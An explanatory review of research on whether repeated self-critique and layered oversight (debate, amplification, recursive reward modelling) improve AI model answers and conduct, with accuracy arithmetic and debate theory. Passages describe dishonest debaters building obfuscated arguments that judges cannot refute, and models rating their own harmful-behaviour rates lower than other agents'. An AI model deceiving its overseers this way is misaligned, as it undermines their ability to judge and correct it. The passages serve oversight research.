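# Whether deeper recursive oversight or self-critique improves or degrades the behaviour of AI models

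## What is repeated, and what counts as better behaviour

In recursive oversight and self-critique, AI models check the work of AI models. A model that critiques itself rereads its own answer and may rewrite it. Under recursive oversight, a second model reviews the answer, a third model or a person reviews that review, and more reviewers can be added. Developers hope that more checking produces better answers, and sometimes it does. In a fair number of experiments, though, the extra checking changed nothing, and in some it turned right answers into wrong ones.

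A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Being good at this does not make it truthful or helpful, so developers train it further on human judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected people's rankings of model outputs, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. People preferred answers from the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers also reward verified answers directly in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the result.

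Most other work still needs a person's judgement, but a model acting as an agent, with tools and a goal, can work faster than a person can review it or outside the reviewer's expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) centres its account of supervision on this problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably judge the work of stronger models. One obvious approach is to have another model help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who saw critiques written by a model found more flaws in answers than people who worked alone, and took little extra time. It is harder to know what happens when the model's help also needs checking.

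### Four kinds of depth

Depth is how many times, or for how long, a model or overseer re-examines something before anyone uses the result. One arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish its four kinds. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem in which Christina invites 16 friends to a party. A quarter of them will not come, so she needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. The correct answer is 12 bags, costing $24. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, subtracted the four absent friends and then also multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which gave nine bags and $18.

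GPT-3.5 dropped the second subtraction and arrived at $24 when asked to look for problems in its answer and then improve it. This is one revision round, in which the model re-reads its answer and either keeps or changes it. In another round, the model would review the $24 and might change it. Every round has a correction rate, the share of wrong answers it makes right, and a corruption rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong.

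A critic could instead leave the $18 answer unchanged and point out that it removes the absent friends twice. This is a critique of the answer. A critique of that critique would judge whether the complaint is sound, and each further judgement adds a critique level. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains why more than one level could be useful. A person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, so a model points it out, but the model's objection may itself be flawed. In the paper's example, Bali looks like a better holiday than Alaska until somebody objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and that objection looks decisive until somebody mentions the two-week expedited service. Each step can change the judge's opinion of the answer, but nobody rewrites the answer itself.

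Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model generates as working before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while a reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle before answering "coffee bean". In Christina's case, longer reasoning might catch the double subtraction before anyone saw a figure.

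Finally, there are layers of oversight. Suppose a person must approve the $24 and uses a model to check it. Somebody then has to vouch for that model, perhaps using an earlier one. Layers can vary independently of critique levels, though the two are easy to confuse. A single overseer who writes a critique and then criticises it has produced two levels in one layer. In a chain of three overseers, each might only judge answers with help from the overseer below.

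Because of these differences, a result for one kind of depth should not be assumed to hold for another. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors partway through models' working and found that a range of open models corrected them as they continued the same response, including models without special training for long reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that separate revision rounds lowered accuracy. Both findings can be true. Huang and colleagues suggest that a request for review acts as an extra prompt, which can lead a model to abandon an answer that was already the best it had, and a model that corrects an error partway through its working has received no such request.

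The timing of a critique also matters. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a critique used at answering time affects one episode and leaves the model unchanged (unless the system stores the critique in a memory), while a critique used in training alters the model's weights and so affects every later answer. A bad critique of Christina's sum spoils one party budget if it is used at answering time, but can do damage indefinitely if it is used in training.

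A test may also run fewer rounds of reflection than its stated depth. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, in which a model reflects and tries again whenever it judges its own answer wrong, with up to three rounds. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its answer right on every question and never retried, so its "reflection" score measured only its first answers.

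### Three things called behaviour

"Better behaviour", like "more depth", is a loose term. Papers use it to mean correctness, following safety rules, or what a model says about its own dispositions.

Correctness is the simplest to measure. Christina's problem has one right figure, so a program can check the model's answer against it. Many tasks have no answer key, and researchers then tend to ask which of two outputs people prefer rather than which is correct. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of six models in which repeated revision often improved the wording but not the substance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports the same pattern in literary translation, where fluency, style and terminology improved much more than fidelity to the original.

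Safety conduct concerns how often a model lies under pressure, misuses a tool or breaks a policy it was told to follow. One answer reveals little about this, so evaluators have to measure a rate over many staged situations. They also have to measure usefulness, since a model that refuses everything breaks no rules. The same treatment can also move conduct and correctness in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues note that models can judge quite well whether a reply is inappropriate even where they struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. A round of self-review could therefore make a chatbot more considerate but worse at arithmetic.

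Results about conduct probably also generalize less well from one model to another than results about capability. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the variation in each kind of behaviour was specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for capability, meaning which subjects are hard for a model, and as high as about 97% for policy violations by agents. An experiment on one model's rule-breaking may therefore describe only that model, whereas an experiment on its arithmetic is some guide to what will be difficult for other models.

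Models' descriptions of their own behaviour differ widely from what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models the economists' distinction between stated preferences, what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, what they do choose. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models caved to pushback, lied or broke policy under various conditions, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models could roughly predict how AI assistants behave, but showed no detectable special knowledge of themselves. On harmful behaviours, they put their own rates about 15 percentage points below the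 rate they gave for a generic agent. The frontier models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no more accurate about themselves than the small ones.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found, across 25 models, that self-reports poorly predict behaviour, even in scenarios written to match the questionnaire. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words. A model that describes itself as more cautious after long reflection may therefore not act more cautiously, so researchers still have to observe its behaviour.

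### External feedback and the equal-compute baseline

Researchers need two controls to interpret an experiment on depth correctly. One is for external feedback, which is information from outside the model about whether an answer is right, such as from a test, a tool or a person. Self-correction, in the strict sense, uses no external feedback.

Huang and colleagues found that several well-known gains had relied on the answer key to decide when to stop revising. For example, a model that answers $18 is told to revise, and the process stops once it reaches the correct answer, $24. Because the model never revises a correct answer, its accuracy cannot fall. But anyone who has the key doesn't need the model. Plenty of other external feedback is available in real use, such as the result of running code, so this objection doesn't apply to external feedback in general. Chen and colleagues rank feedback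 signals by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated improvement follows that ranking. Even good feedback may not help, because, as Tayal and colleagues note, a model may receive an accurate error message and misidentify the cause.

The wording of the review request can also add information. If the request spells out a requirement that the original question left vague, the second answer will improve for reasons unrelated to reviewing.

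The other control is for the amount of computing. Self-Refine, in which a model alternately criticises and rewrites its answer, calls the model seven times over three rounds. Mirzaei compares this with seven independent attempts, taking the most common answer as final. This majority vote is the usual equal-compute baseline, meaning a simpler method given the same amount of computing. Without it, a gain may show only that more computing helps.

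In one of Mirzaei's comparisons, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 72.0% of 150 grade-school maths problems right with a single attempt at each. Three copies of the model debating over two rounds got 74.0%, but they generated almost nine times as much text. A majority vote using that same amount of text got 79.2%. Across 36 such comparisons, no method reliably beat the majority vote. In ten of them the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved the model inspecting its own output.

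In the same experiments, judging nearly caught up with majority voting in the larger model, but rewriting did not. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the best of its own eight answers, it scored 8.0 and 11.3 points lower on the two maths tests than majority voting over the same eight. At 7 billion parameters, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Rewriting at that size still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote using the same amount of compute.

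Mirzaei tested only small models on mathematics, and voting does not always beat refinement. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat parallel voting at matched compute on several larger open models. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining, scored 11.7 points above a vote over twenty answers on one competition-maths set, using nearly the same number of tokens. Comparisons like these can support a claim that depth helps because they hold compute roughly equal. For methods that merge several drafts into one, *Learning to Refine* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, which takes a vote over the same drafts and credits refinement only with the improvement over that vote.

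The voting baseline works only when answers can match, as two answers of $24 do. Two essays or two long agent runs never match, so this control is hardest to apply in many of the settings where safe behaviour matters most.

### Where the dispute came from

In 2018, three overlapping groups of researchers proposed forms of layered oversight for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and hands them to copies of the model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents already trained help people evaluate the next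 agent. Leike and colleagues stated their assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They noted that checking the answer to a bare yes-or-no question may be no easier than finding it, though asking for an explanation should restore the advantage.

Five years later, researchers applied the same idea to the more modest goal of getting better answers from a chatbot. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) reported that self-critique improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but by almost nothing in mathematics. In October, Huang and colleagues removed the answer keys from experiments of this sort and found that accuracy on reasoning problems fell. GPT-4's score on grade-school maths dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of self-critique.

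This finding did not test the 2018 proposals themselves, in which a human judge or overseer anchors the process and models need not mark their own work, but it did bear on their underlying assumption about how easy evaluation is. Huang and colleagues traced the failure to the models' inability to judge whether their reasoning was correct, which means evaluation was not easy enough for those models on those problems. The exception for bare answers does not apply, because the models could see their full working.

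Chen and colleagues find that almost every new system in their survey ties its critiques to something external, such as code execution or search results, and that papers on unaided self-correction have since become rare. Recursive oversight has been tested less. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

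## Theory: when repeated revision must help or harm

Madaan and colleagues found that self-critique mostly helped, while Huang and colleagues found that it hurt. These results need not conflict. Even if a model fixes the same share of its mistakes and spoils the same share of its good answers in two experiments, it can improve in one and get worse in the other, because the net effect also depends on how many answers were good to begin with. The same calculation also predicts what further rounds will do.

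### One round

A round of revision adds one to the score for each wrong answer the model corrects and subtracts one for each right answer it makes wrong. Answers that stay right or stay wrong do not change the score.

Let p be the accuracy before the round, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. A share 1 − p of the questions start wrong, and the model corrects a fraction c of those. A share p start right, and it corrupts a fraction g of those. Accuracy therefore changes by

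(1 − p)c − pg

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is an accounting identity, not an empirical model. It holds exactly for any set of questions for which both answers were recorded. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng derived it independently the same year.

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate, c/g, equals p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy, the correction rate must therefore be three times the corruption rate, and at 95% it must be nineteen times. A model that starts at 95% and spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every mistake.

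Suppose a model that revises its answers corrects 20% of its wrong ones and spoils 2% of its right ones. If it first gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, it corrects 40 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 16 of the 800 right ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82.4%. On an easier set of 1,000 questions, where it first gets 950 right, revision at the same rates corrects 10 answers and spoils 19, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%.

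Real models show the same pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open-weight models corrected their wrong answers and corrupted their right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school maths, each corrected 35.0% of their errors. The larger model was the safer reviser, corrupting 5.4% of its right answers compared with 19.1% for the smaller one. Yet the larger model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points and the smaller one's rose by 25.5, because the larger had started at 89% and the smaller at 17%. Judged by net change alone, the smaller model would wrongly appear safer.

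Whether revision helps a given model can vary, as can the rates at which the model corrects wrong answers and corrupts right ones. Reitich gave two models the same 500 arithmetic problems and had each solve them again after seeing the other's worked solution. This tests help from a second model rather than self-correction. After seeing Mistral's working, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After seeing Llama's working, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted only 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The different starting points explain part of the contrast, but the rates also differed. Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers and corrupted 27% of its right ones, while Mistral corrected 80% and corrupted 6%.

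Small changes to the request also affect the results of revision. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, the model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the request also contained material written by Mistral. Zhang held the first answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the wording of the review instruction. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell under all five wordings, but least under a neutral one. Wordings that pushed the models to switch answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

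### Many rounds

If c and g stay the same from one round to the next, the calculation can simply run again from the new accuracy. An answer is right after the next round either because it was right and survived, or because it was wrong and the model fixed it:

next accuracy = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c = c + (1 − c − g)p

Accuracy stops moving once gains and losses cancel, and solving the break-even condition for p gives the accuracy at which this happens, L = c/(c + g). At L the next accuracy is also L, so L = c + (1 − c − g)L. Subtracting this from the equation above leaves

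next accuracy − L = (1 − c − g)(p − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − c − g. With c = 0.20 and g = 0.02, the limit is 90.9% and the factor is 0.78, so each round closes 22% of the remaining gap.

| Revision rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from a start of 80% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy from a start of 95% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 91.3% |

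As long as c + g is below 1, accuracy moves in only one direction. A model that loses accuracy in the first round will keep losing it in every later round, by smaller and smaller amounts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same curve in different notation:

Acc_t = Upp − α^t(Upp − Acc_0)

Here Acc_0 is the initial accuracy and Acc_t the accuracy after t rounds. Their "confidence level" CL is the share of right answers that the model keeps, which is 1 − g, and their "critique score" CS is c. They define Upp as CS/(1 − CL + CS), which equals c/(c + g), and α as CL − CS, which equals 1 − c − g. "Upp" is short for upper bound, but it is an upper bound only for a model that starts below it. When they asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" about grade-school maths, its accuracy started above Upp and fell towards it.

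An odd consequence is that starting accuracy doesn't affect final accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting right and wrong first answers so that Llama3-8B started at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. It ended at the same accuracy each time. So if a model is given only correct answers, revising them will lower its accuracy to its usual level.

If revision uses an answer key to stop as soon as an answer is right, as in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, g is zero and accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)^t(1 − p). This approaches 100% as t grows, for any correction rate c above zero. Yang and colleagues take this result as a reason to prefer external feedback, since a good test or tool comes close to an answer key.

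Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and compared the resulting forecast with five actual rounds, using eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination. The predicted and actual curves lie close together in their plots, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the error. The set-up also favoured the theory, because each round showed the model only its latest answer.

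Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, report that the predicted limits for one 7-billion-parameter model on five maths benchmarks were off by 2.88% on average. Three of the five were within 0.1%, so the other two must have been off by about seven points on average. Some of the agreement may also be automatic. Over a long run of revisions, answers become right about as often as they become wrong, and when the two counts are equal, c/(c + g) is the average accuracy of the run. Rates taken from the same run they are meant to predict would then match it even if the theory were wrong. A forecast from the first round, like Yang and colleagues', is a harder test.

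### What published totals hide

Most papers report accuracy before and after revision, but not how individual answers changed. Reitich uses Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4 to show how little can be inferred about those changes from accuracy alone. After one round of self-critique on 200 problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183, so GPT-4 must have corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it could have corrected anywhere from none of them (and corrupted eight) to all nine (and corrupted seventeen), a correction rate between 0% and 100%.

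If GPT-4 corrected none of its nine wrong answers, its accuracy would fall toward zero with repeated rounds. If it corrected all nine, its accuracy would level off at about 92%, and nearly all of the decline had happened after one round.

Huang and colleagues' second round left 178 right answers, which is enough to estimate both rates if they are constant. The number of right answers fell by eight in the first round and five in the second, so each change is 5/8 of the one before and c + g is 0.375. Putting that into the first-round identity gives a correction rate of about 32% and a corruption rate of about 6%, or roughly three corrections and eleven corruptions in the first round. Accuracy would then approach a limit of about 85%. This estimate is rough, because one answer more or less in the second round would move the limit by three to five points.

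The result is easier to interpret in the version of the experiment with an answer key. Revision could not make a right answer wrong there, so, as Reitich notes, the rise from 191 to 195 right answers must have come from exactly four corrections. In the ordinary case, only a record of each question's answers before and after revision can show how many were corrected and how many were made wrong.

### Where constant rates break down

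The forecast assumes that c and g stay constant, so it can be wrong even though the accounting identity always holds. The most obvious reason for c and g to change is that some errors are easier to fix than others.

The earlier example had 1,000 questions and 800 right answers. For simplicity, we can now assume that the model never makes a right answer wrong. In each round, it has a 40% chance of fixing each of 100 of the wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other 100. It fixes 40 in the first round, so the measured correction rate is 20%, and the formula predicts 100% accuracy in the long run. In the second round it fixes 24 of the remaining 160, or 15%, and in the third about 14 of 136, or 11%. The rate falls because the model fixes some of the fixable errors each round, so the errors it can't fix make up a growing share of those left. Those 100 errors keep accuracy from rising above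 90%.

The corruption rate g can also drop over successive rounds, because the least stable right answers are lost first and those that remain are harder to overturn. The forecast may therefore overstate the losses from corruption. The effect isn't always large. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant over successive rounds for Llama3-8B.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, 2025) avoid the averaging problem by applying the two-rate model to one question at a time, so that each has its own limit and speed. They ran an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for up to 80 rounds on nine competition problems that it had failed to solve by a majority vote over 128 attempts. The problems that the model went on to solve differed in both limit and speed. Two settled quickly at a high rate of correct answers, and two settled just as quickly but with a large share of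 answers still wrong. On another, the rate of correct answers was still rising slowly after 80 rounds.

The model solved five of the nine questions by a vote across 64 parallel runs, including some questions whose limit was well below 100%. Liu and colleagues explain that correct runs all reach the same answer while wrong ones scatter, so the right answer can win the vote even when the model is more likely to corrupt a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A limit of 30% is a loss on a question the model usually gets right, but a large gain on one it almost never does. Each of the 64 runs needed up to 160 extra calls to the model, so the method used far more compute than the 128 single attempts it was compared with.

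Pooling different kinds of questions also makes forecasts less accurate when the next test set has a different mix. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting. Rates pooled over all five levels predicted accuracy on a fresh sample with the same mix to within 0.8 points on average. When the target set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and estimating the rates separately by level reduced it to 3.8. Ordinary word problems don't come labelled by level. Reitich tried question length and five other visible features as substitutes, but they separated the questions only weakly.

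Under the identity, a stronger model already has to meet a stricter condition for revision to help, because it has fewer errors to fix. Those errors may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on 500 maths problems each. The best, DeepSeek, corrected 17% of its errors, and the two weaker models corrected a share 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. The paper attributes this to strong models making "deeper" errors. On these figures, revision would become a net loss for DeepSeek, which made 30 errors, if it corrupted more than about 1% of its right answers. For GPT-3.5, which made 168 errors, the threshold would be roughly 14%.

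But 17% of 30 is only five answers, which is weak evidence for a general law. Zhang's results don't follow the pattern either. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that started at about 80% accuracy on grade-school maths corrected 48% of its errors, a larger share than Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 17%. It seems safer to say that the correction rate can fall as models improve than that it must.

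The other assumption is that two wrong answers are equally likely to be corrected, however they came to be wrong. Reitich tested something close to this with a chain of two steps. Mistral answered a problem, then answered again after seeing Llama 3.2's working. Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's second answer and replaced it if it looked wrong. If only the correctness of that second answer affects the last step, combining the rates for the two steps should reproduce the rates across the whole chain.

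Within a single batch of 600 problems, the combined probabilities nearly matched the directly measured ones. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.06, although one group of problems had a gap of 0.13. Rates from two batches predicted a third less well, with gaps of 0.10 to 0.17. These gaps shrank to between 0.02 and 0.03 when Reitich weighted the initially right and initially wrong problems by their numbers, so small samples probably explain much of the discrepancy. The type of problem mattered more. In one batch, a single pooled forecast of final accuracy was off by 12 points on pairs of simultaneous equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points. These tests involved two different operations in a row, so they are only indirect evidence about one model revising itself ten times.

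There is some sign that the two rates change between rounds in actual revision loops. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) ran GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks. When they repeatedly asked it to reconsider, it changed its answer and then changed back on 14.5% of them. The two-rate model allows individual reversals like these, but with c + g below 1 it does not allow overall accuracy to dip and then recover, as it did under Self-Refine in the same experiment. A small dip over 440 tasks could be chance, but a large or repeatable one would mean that the rates had changed between rounds.

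### When to revise and when to stop

With constant rates, accuracy never peaks at an intermediate number of rounds. If accuracy starts above c/(c + g), the best number of rounds is zero. If it starts below, every round helps a little, and the only reason to stop is the extra computation.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a working system. MarkovScale first estimates the chance that the model's initial answer to a question is right, and allows revision only if that chance is below c/(c + g) plus a margin for modelling error. For questions that pass, it calculates how many rounds the model needs to reach a target accuracy T:

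rounds = log((T − L)/(p − L)) / log(1 − c − g), rounded up

Their derivation finds that this gives a useful answer only when the target lies between the starting accuracy and the limit. In the running example, a model that starts at 80% needs six rounds to reach 88% and will never reach 92%. (The main text of the paper also offers a shortcut, a single round whenever the target is below the limit. That can't be right in general, since one round from 80% gets only to 82.4%.)

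On 500 competition problems, with up to eight rounds, the full system scored 95.0%, against 91.2% for unrestricted revision. Removing the stopping rule left accuracy unchanged and raised the average token count from about 17,100 to 20,100, as expected from the theory. Removing only the gate also left accuracy unchanged, so it is hard to attribute the 3.8-point gain to either part. The system also gets external feedback from a separate model that grades mathematical reasoning, so the limit for unaided revision does not apply to it.

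MarkovScale also has difficulty with differences between questions. Wang and colleagues tried to predict c and g for each question, but the predictions were too unstable, so they used one average pair for each dataset. The gate therefore applies the same correction rate to the hardest question as to the easiest. If revision never corrects the hardest errors, the gate will send the model back to questions where revising doesn't help.

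Letting the model decide when it has finished carries a different risk, that of stopping on a wrong solution. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for Olympiad problems that accepts a solution after five consecutive successful checks and gives up after ten consecutive failures. Liu and colleagues tried it on their nine hard problems, and it solved two, while their own method, which ignores the verdicts and keeps revising, solved five. They explain the result using a simplified version without the ten-failure rule. If a wrong solution is at least as likely to pass five checks in a row as a revision is to fix it, a run that starts from a wrong solution has at most an even chance of ending on a right one. A checker that approves wrong solutions 80% of the time will approve the same one five times in a row about a third of the time. On problems where revision rarely succeeds, the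 pipeline is therefore likely to accept a wrong solution.

Wu and colleagues take a more modest approach. Their system restores the previous answer whenever its own estimate of the error rises after a revision. Removing this rollback lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1%. Rollback lowers g while still allowing attempts at correction, but it is only as reliable as the error estimate.

Zhang trained a gate for each model and task to predict whether an answer should be revised, based on the first answer and the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the separation between training and test questions has not been confirmed for all of the gates. Even so, some gates did much worse than revising every answer. On a test of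 causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%.

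## Theory: what is gained and lost when overseers check overseers

A model that revises its own answer has to find a mistake it has just failed to notice. Giving the check to a separate overseer avoids this problem, but then somebody may need to check the overseer. Adding layers of oversight makes sense if each check is easier than the work below it. Leike and colleagues give an example from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with the known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route. A critique is usually shorter and narrower than the work it criticises, so judging the critique may be easier still.

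Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as an illustration. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program with superhuman skill at the game, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, the first can answer, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. A narrower judgement isn't always easier, though. An amateur who can see who won may still be unable to say which moves were mistakes.

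### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In amplification, a person and several copies of a model answer a question together, and the model then learns to give the same answer alone. Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side:

1. A person takes a question, puts a useful subquestion to a copy of the model, reads the reply, repeats this a few times and then answers the original question.
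2. A separate model learns to imitate the person's part, which saves human time.
3. The imitator, working with copies of the main model, answers many more questions.
4. The main model learns to predict those answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person gets no useful help and the model learns only what the person can answer unaided. Once the model can give those simple answers, they help the person answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. If this continues, the model comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person. To compare two designs for a transit system, for instance, the person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and the question about cost would split again into construction, maintenance and disruption. Splitting questions this way can be very inefficient and still work,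 because the team only has to do slightly better than one copy of the model for the model to have something to learn.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points of a 64-point network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, using about twice as much computation per question. However, a hand-written algorithm split the questions, so the tests didn't measure whether people can split real ones. Even on these artificial problems, accuracy fell slightly with each added level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level needed several correct answers from the level below.

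In recursive reward modelling, a reward model learns from a person's feedback to score an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to score well. The first agent is trained on feedback from a person working unaided. It then helps that person judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and each generation adds a layer of oversight. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the person too long, so assistant agents would summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop.

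The person does a smaller share of the judging in each generation of agents. The assessment also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses a novel's dialogue, for example, the new agent may write it any way at all. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose what to assess and another could look for omissions. They left open whether the mistakes of one generation would lead to larger mistakes in the next.

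### Debate and the power of optimal play

Debate adds levels of critique. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. After training, a developer can skip the debate and ask for an answer directly. The method rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

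The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one path through it. Each agent picks its strongest reply, and an agent that switches to another line of argument loses. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to judge.

To work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, such a judge can solve the problems in a class known as P. If someone supplies an answer to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP, such as the round trip. Every extra round of debate reaches one level further up a ladder of harder classes. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play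 can solve every problem in PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

This means that one debater can open with a statement x₀ and, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), answer with a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts.

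One example is counting the primes up to 100. There are 25, of which 15 are below 50 and 10 above. A debater who claims there are 26 must also give counts for the two halves that add up to 26, so at least one of those counts is false. The opponent points to a half with a false count, the debater splits it again, and within seven halvings they are arguing over a single number, such as 91. The judge, who until then has only had to add, finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime.

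The opponent in this example has to know the true count for each half. That is easy for numbers up to 100 and infeasible for numbers hundreds of digits long, but the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misapplies the rules. Human judges may instead favour what they already believed, and training only approximates optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible training failure in which both agents learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

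### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters in their trials with people could often build such arguments. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments" and thought the problem might also limit amplification.

Prime numbers again provide an example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but neither knows which. The opponent can only guess a range, then guess again when the debater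 splits that range into ten smaller ones. If one claim in ten is false each time, the opponent will reach the flaw after five rounds in about one debate in 100,000.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. That form can be too long for any model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short, as the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains. Splitting the argument and exploring one path would avoid this length but bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

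Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still split the argument into subclaims but no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. A prover gives an answer and breaks the case for it into subclaims. An estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In every round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability with the one its new probabilities imply, and the prover scores if it correctly predicted the direction of the discrepancy. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

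In the ten-range example, the estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover would have to find a range where that estimate is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factors either. It will usually pick a range where the claim is true, and there the estimator is off by only 10 points. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither it nor the estimator can locate.

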